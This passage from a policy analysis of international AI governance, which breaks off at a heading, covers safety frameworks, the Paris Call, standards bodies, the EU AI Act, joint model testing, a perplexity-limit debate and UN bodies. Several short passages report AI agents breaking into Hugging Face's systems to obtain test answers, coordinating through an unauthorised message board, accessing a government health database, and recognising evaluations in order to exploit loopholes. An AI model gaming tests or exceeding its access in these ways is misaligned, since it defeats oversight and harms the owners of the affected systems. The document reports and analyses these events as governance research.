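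In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, turned the code into a standard questionnaire for companies and began publishing their answers. Hersey (2025) reported from the Paris summit that developers faced a growing number of overlapping voluntary schemes, with patchy results, but that the Hiroshima process was at least standardising the questions. Speakers there also thought that legislation might be needed to get a clear picture of the risks. The questionnaire makes companies' claims easier to compare, but it doesn't make them more reliable, because the companies write their own answers.

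The G7 meeting at Evian in June 2026, held while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, produced nothing conclusive. Five months later, a new declaration, the Paris Call, listed Evian among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for it, and four of the seven G7 members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed. A gradualist would count the declaration as a delayed result of Evian, but it could equally be a response to the AI break-ins that companies disclosed over the summer.

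### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park is the gradualists' attempt to establish a shared set of facts. Governments at the Seoul summit backed Bengio to lead it, and an interim version came out the same month. The first full edition, 298 pages long, followed in January 2025.

About a hundred independent experts contribute to each edition. Around thirty governments, together with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They review evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, and they make no policy recommendations. In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary line by line. The AI report therefore runs less risk of political distortion, but governments can disown it more easily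 because they never agreed to its wording.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

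The finding about loopholes was supported a few months later, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to their test. But the timing shows how hard it is for an annual report to keep up with a technology that changes every month, and the team now publishes shorter updates between editions. Agreement on facts has so far led to little agreement on action. The Paris summit opened less than two weeks after the first edition came out, and the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

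### What companies promised at Seoul, and what they did

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments consist of eight promises. The central ones, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes, work as a sequence:

- The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".
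- It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.
- If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other promises concern internal accountability, investment in safety methods, and openness about how the company carries out its commitments and whether outsiders take part. The last step in the sequence is strong for a voluntary text because it covers development as well as release, but each company chooses its own thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this arrangement as self-referential because companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

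Signatories had to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the time METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices. In November 2025, eight signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese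 companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises decisions about them. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their commitments.

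These scores rate what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Young industries will also do badly against a benchmark from aviation. The more telling figure is 54%, which a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. That is three times the median, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

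The commitments in a framework also have to last when the company revises it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Readers could not learn of 64% of the significant changes from the company's own account of the revision, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy for each revision of its policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

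A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually, with no second human coder. Repeat runs agreed closely, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. Some of the weakenings may be sensible corrections to badly drafted early promises. Still, the 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary commitments grow stronger with practice.

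The evidence is more favorable to gradualism for the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, though the members include the largest and most closely watched developers, which would probably have scored better anyway.

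The best evidence for the gradualists is that safety frameworks, a voluntary practice that spread through a summit, became law within about two years, as their theory predicts. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires its signatories to have a framework and send each update to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one, and to publish any significant change within thirty days with a justification. Fines there can reach $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. However, the EU and California adopted these rules separately, not through an international agreement. Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum.

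### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and leaves the text open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine states. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It does not include Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list.

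The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026). The Dutch list also lacks xAI, every Chinese developer, and former summit hosts India and South Korea. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's signature is a gain, since it had refused to sign the previous Paris text because it was too vague.

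The verbs matter in a document like this. Signatories "commit" or "agree" to some things and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Clause | What signatories commit or agree to | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common evaluation framework | Build a shared framework for evaluating models and managing risk; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository | The part that existing networks can play in making results comparable |
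| 2. Responsibility, governments | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or accept | The need for laws on who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| 2. Responsibility, developers | Comply with those standards; disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; build in ways to shut models down | The danger of people stripping out safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring and of protecting internal researchers |
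| 3. Information sharing | Share information and set up early warning; governments offer safe channels for whistleblowers | The value of classifying incidents the same way, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |

The first clause covers loss of control and misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Publishing results in a standard format would help countries that have no testers of their own. The text gives no date for this and names nobody to run the repository.

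The second clause has the toughest language, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the standards are those of "competent national authorities". A developer in the EU must follow a law backed by fines, while one in a country that has set no standards has nothing to comply with. The promise on outside evaluation is also limited to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could probably continue to do so.

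Shutdown mechanisms are the most concrete item. Developers must be able to restrict, pause or stop a model during training and internal use as well as after release. Coverage before release matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The text does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism. It also covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people run. The wording on removed safeguards is weaker still, perhaps because several signatories publish or host open-weight models.

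In the third clause, governments firmly commit to whistleblower channels. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help and what it would cover.

Official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ by one word. The versions from the Élysée, the French president's office, and the Dutch government include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it. The difference has little practical effect because none of the three clauses explains how verification would work.

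### The missing limits and penalties

CeSIA judged that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Without them, a company can gain by accepting a risk that its competitor treats as intolerable. Before the 2025 Paris summit, *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*, from the European think tank CFG, had already asked governments to take first steps towards international risk thresholds, since 27 of them had agreed at Seoul to help identify them. By November 2026 that work had produced no common threshold for the Paris Call to adopt.

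The call also has no penalties, and Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. A signatory that falls short risks only its reputation, and Zhu's results suggest that a company can often avoid reputational damage by quietly rewriting the promise.

Gradualists can answer that a common evaluation framework has to come first, because a limit is of little use until people can measure whether a model has crossed it. They can add that penalties would have meant fewer signatories. The United States would not sign even the voluntary version, and a stricter one might have driven away companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, leaving a strong agreement among states with few frontier developers. The clause on national standards also lets governments strengthen the commitments later without renegotiating the agreement.

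The point about signatures is convincing for the companies but less so for the nine governments, which could have accepted firmer duties for themselves, such as a date by which each would adopt safety standards. Some limits also don't need precise measurement. The companies' own frameworks already describe in words the capabilities they consider too dangerous to release without safeguards, and governments could have adopted a common version of one or two of these descriptions.

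The lack of dates is a problem even by the gradualists' own standards. Because the Seoul commitments had a deadline, outsiders could tell that eight companies had missed it. They won't be able to tell whether the Paris Call's signatories are late unless the signatories add a timetable. Britain may give them an occasion to add one, because it wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 when it takes the chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it decides by consensus.

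## The case for common tests and technical standards

The Paris Call commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating models. Supporters of technical standards want governments to finish that work before negotiating any limits.

A shared rule needs a shared definition of what it forbids, a shared way to test for it, and some reason for each country to trust the others' testers. Suppose ten states forbid the release of any model that gives serious help with biological weapons. A tester in Tokyo asks a model 200 questions and accepts its first answers. A tester in London gives the same model search tools, repeated attempts and a month of expert attention. The two can easily reach opposite verdicts about whether the help is serious, and both governments will believe they are keeping the agreement.

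Standards also let countries cooperate without having the same laws. Many countries already accept one another's laboratory results on ordinary products, because accreditation bodies, including American and Chinese ones, check laboratories against the same international standard. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* proposes similar recognition for AI. A country could admit a model without further procedures once another country with adequate AI laws had found it low-risk, so the developer would not have to repeat tests.

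### How an international standard is made

The most active international body in this field is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), known as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Both parent organisations are private. Their members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and industry experts do much of the drafting. A standard normally goes through six stages:

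1. **Proposal.** A member proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve, and in a large committee at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. **Working draft.** Those experts write a first text.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment and the experts revise until there is consensus, which means that no important group still opposes a substantial point.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
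5. **Approval.** National bodies vote yes or no on the final text, usually within eight weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. **Publication.** ISO and the IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

ISO estimates that developing a standard takes about three years. A standard proposed and approved for development just after the Bletchley Park summit would be reaching publication about now, and would mostly reflect the models of 2024. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) adds that the committee cannot set its own agenda, because it works on what its members propose, and that members typically revise a standard only every five years. The paywall on ISO standards also keeps some potential users out.

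By 2024 the committee had mostly produced terminology and general guidance, including documents on risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Fort found much less on how to measure and test AI, which is what an agreement on frontier models would need most. The alternatives also have problems. The standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, draws its participants disproportionately from the United States. Some major American companies left the standards work of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, because of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals.

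### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known product, is a management standard like the ones many factories follow for quality. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation does these things.

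The auditor certifies the management system and does not test whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its operators. Two certified companies can accept very different levels of risk, as long as each follows its own procedure. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 but was among the companies that disclosed AI break-ins in 2026. The certificate may still be useful, since a company with clear responsibilities and records should find and fix such problems faster. But a government would be wrong to treat it as evidence that a model is safe.

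### From a standard to European law

In the EU, a standard can have legal weight while remaining voluntary. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular requirements of a law. Their joint AI committee drafts the text, sometimes starting from an ISO/IEC standard, and national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point the text is a harmonised standard, and Article 40 of the AI Act gives any firm that follows it a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers.

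Under the presumption, a firm that follows the standard counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. A firm can also comply without following the standard, but it then has to prove this with its own evidence.

The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023, and the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation that October. The drafters couldn't reuse ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged because it centres on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure to publish the main standards by late 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to as late as December 2027 for some and August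 2028 for others. It gave the missing standards as a main reason.

This delay is good evidence for putting measurement first. The EU passed a law in 2024 that firms could not confidently follow because nobody had worked out the details. The EU's experience with general-purpose models was different.

### The Code of Practice and the EU's new powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with no harmonised standard in place. Independent experts had written a Code of Practice as a substitute, which the Commission published that July. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. Developers that sign the code must assess these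 models for at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it doesn't give them the formal presumption. Companies that don't sign remain subject to the Act if they offer models in Europe, and must show compliance another way.

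Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

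So a legislature can bind frontier developers before the standards exist. The drawback is that the code lets each company decide what levels of risk are acceptable, and the AI Office has to judge those decisions one by one. Two companies could run the same test, get the same result and act differently, and both could defensibly claim to be following the code.

### The network of institutes and its joint tests

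ISO committees are too slow to work out how to test a new kind of model, and much of this work has therefore moved to the AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

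The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that led to the network but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. China is not a member. Araujo and colleagues found that a Chinese AI Safety Network existed in 2024 but seemed to have little government involvement.

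In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network had refocused on the science behind evaluation. Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names. The narrower, technical purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

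The main practical work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its ability in several languages, and how often it made false statements about a text it had been given. They ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and the network published lessons about method rather than a verdict on the model. Small differences in test setup changed the results, as did the techniques that hosts use to run large models more efficiently. Two countries that appear to be testing the same model can therefore, in effect, be testing slightly different ones.

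Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the aim was to see how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Some of the variation came from the testing itself, because literal translations missed local context and AI graders did not always agree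 with human reviewers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Testers ran both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and again focused on testing methods rather than on ranking the models. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because their scores also depend on which tools they have, how many attempts they get and how long they are allowed to work.

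These lessons led to *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One of its first steps is to define an evaluation's purpose before choosing the tests. The network produced the guide about twenty months after its first meeting, noticeably faster than ISO would have. But the guide isn't binding, and none of the three exercises produced a finding about a model that another government had to accept. The exercises have mainly shown why governments can't yet accept each other's results without checking them.

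### What a test can miss

Two problems with the tests would remain even with better coordination. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but it can't easily prove that the ability is missing. A model that fails today may succeed next month with a better tool, more time or some extra training. A standard test can make this worse, because if it is public, developers can train on it until the score loses its meaning. A secret test avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Standards bodies would probably do better to set rules for how hard testers must try, what access they need and how they report results, and let the test questions change.

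The other problem is that a model may notice that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to become still more aware of evaluation and training (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

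If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, every institute that uses that test will misjudge the model in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This matters especially for countries that accept each other's results. Some variety between countries' tests is therefore worth keeping, even though it makes results harder to compare.

### The argument over perplexity

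In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about what to measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The measurement comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. For each fragment, testers look up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, and perplexity is the loss turned back into an ordinary number:

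loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct fragment), and perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the prediction error, or loss, of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a successor to the current practice of monitoring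 a model by reading its written reasoning.

Such a limit might not be far away. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Altman and Brockman's 30 November essay calling for limits on superintelligence brought the proposal wider attention. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss makes a poor limit.

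The most serious problem is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, includes some of Kaplan's figures. The last column shows Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
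| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

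The companies' numbers also aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim had pointed out on the day of Pachocki's proposal that Anthropic also splits text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 800 on the same page. The loss per fragment is 0.80 if the first model splits the page into 1,000 fragments, and 0.64 if the second splits it into 1,250. The second model would then appear to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first had not reached.

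These two faults look fixable. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text, score every model on it and divide the loss by the number of characters. This is ordinary standards work that the institutes' network could probably do. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, but it is mainly an objection to using loss alone, and Pachocki had asked for other measurements as well. Loss also has an advantage over the compute thresholds governments use now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers loss much better than compute, because much of recent progress seems to come from using the same compute more efficiently.

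Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Together, these measures cover more of the danger, but the company being measured would supply several of the figures, and the capability index in the table is Anthropic's own. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would monitor such figures. The Rupture Brief found no outside check in either OpenAI essay. A government that adopted either company's measure as it stands would let a developer help decide when that developer is subject to the limit.

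### Shared risk thresholds

Even with a perfect measurement of danger, regulators must still decide how much is acceptable. Aviation regulators expect engineers to design airliners so that a catastrophic failure of a system is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They can set a numerical limit because aviation has long records of how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data for frontier AI.

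CFG proposes starting with thresholds described in words. Its interim list covers models that can help synthesise biological agents, copy themselves, or alter and improve their own code, combined with an upper limit on training compute. Experts would turn these thresholds into numbers where they could and revise them regularly. CFG points out that radiology and food safety also relied on expert judgement where data were scarce. It wanted every participating country to have an AI regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the thresholds, but most did not have one by then.

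Which countries should set a standard depends on what it covers. Fort would give safety thresholds to the Seoul signatories, because limits on risk reflect values and these countries are fairly like-minded and quick to act. The United States and China could work together on less contentious standards, such as plans for responding to incidents, and the full ISO/IEC membership could work on shared research methods. This division is politically realistic, but China would not help write the thresholds, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would be free to ignore them outside the signatories' markets.

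### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to bring both powers into the discussion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a common set of global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) confirmed the plan and named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. It would have four guardrails:

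- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The leaders' summit in Manchester will follow on 27–28 November 2027, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report in The Economist.

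The second and third guardrails could become standards fairly directly, since committees know how to write reporting formats and rules for auditors. The first is much harder to standardize. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told Burnham in a letter the day before he spoke that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers intend. Without such methods, a standard can require developers to look for failures and keep a means of intervening, but it cannot certify that a model will always behave as intended.

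Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids Europe's problem of having a law before its standards are ready, but it means Britain would be asking other countries to accept rules that don't yet bind developers in Britain.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Common test methods may be the part both could accept, even though the White House opposes global governance, because each government would still decide what to do with the results. Both countries already vote on AI standards in the ISO/IEC committee. Britain could get their approval by submitting the methods there for adoption, but a proposal agreed in Manchester would normally not become a standard until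 around the end of 2030.

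## The case for a universal system under the United Nations, and China's action plan

Supporters of a universal system want the UN to set the rules for frontier AI because it is the only body that includes every state. If the G20 negotiated the rules instead, more than 170 of the UN's 193 members would have no seat of their own.

The case for a universal system begins with the harm that AI can do across borders. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental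 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Universalists also expect rules written by a few countries to fail in practice. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and a developer that dislikes the rule can move there. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) adds that developing countries often bear heavy compliance costs but have little influence on decisions.

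History only partly supports the case for a universal system. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. Developing countries got extra time and later money to replace the chemicals, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. A small group's rules can therefore spread to everyone if the group makes joining worthwhile. Supporters of a universal system could reply that developing countries were able to bargain for that money only because they took part in the negotiations.

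Many governments now want to discuss AI at the UN. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate this September, up from five speeches four years earlier.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies. One is the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

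The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The panel found that AI capabilities are growing faster than safeguards. It expects the benefits to go mainly to countries that already have strong institutions, skills, data and infrastructure, while others may come to depend on systems not designed for their needs. It also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may act too late if they wait for clear evidence. The first full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

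The findings on safeguards largely repeat those of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's advantage is its reach, because the UN sent its assessment to every government. The panel can also work faster than its annual schedule suggests. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, the panel had published a short brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A second brief, in November, covered languages in which AI models perform worse and can be less safe, a problem the safety institutes' joint tests had also found.

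The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all states and first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The meeting had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reported that he named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities.

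The co-chairs' summary has different recurring themes: gaps in access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. Participants also called for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it. The summary binds no one, because it is the chairs' account of the discussion rather than a text that governments negotiated. The next meeting is in New York.

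Neither body can make rules. The panel may assess the science but not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is only a forum for discussing policy. They also cannot inspect a data centre, demand documents from a company, take a model off the market or penalise a state. The resolution limits both to non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that governments fear most.

### China's thirteen points

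China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States released its own plan. China's plan has thirteen points:

1. Governments, companies and researchers should seize the opportunities of AI together.
2. They should encourage innovation through joint research and fewer barriers to technology.
3. Industries such as manufacturing, health care and farming should adopt AI.
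4. Countries should build power supplies, networks and data centres faster, and help poorer countries do so.
5. Developers should share open-source technology across borders.
6. Countries should increase the supply of good data while protecting privacy.
7. AI should use less energy and water, with common standards for efficiency.
8. Standards bodies should agree on technical norms, working through ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.
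9. Public services should take the lead in using AI and regularly check that it is safe.
10. Countries should assess AI risks, match controls to the level of risk, test systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies.
11. Countries should carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members, including its plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue.
12. Countries should help developing states build AI skills and infrastructure.
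13. Companies, researchers and other groups should take part in governance alongside states.

Most of this is about development, and only the tenth point is mainly about safety. That point calls for testing, emergency planning and sharing information about threats, all of which the heads of American AI companies later requested at the UN. But it contains no capability threshold, ban, deadline or means of checking compliance. The plan offers much more to a government mainly worried about being left behind than to one that fears losing control of AI.

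### The World AI Cooperation Organization

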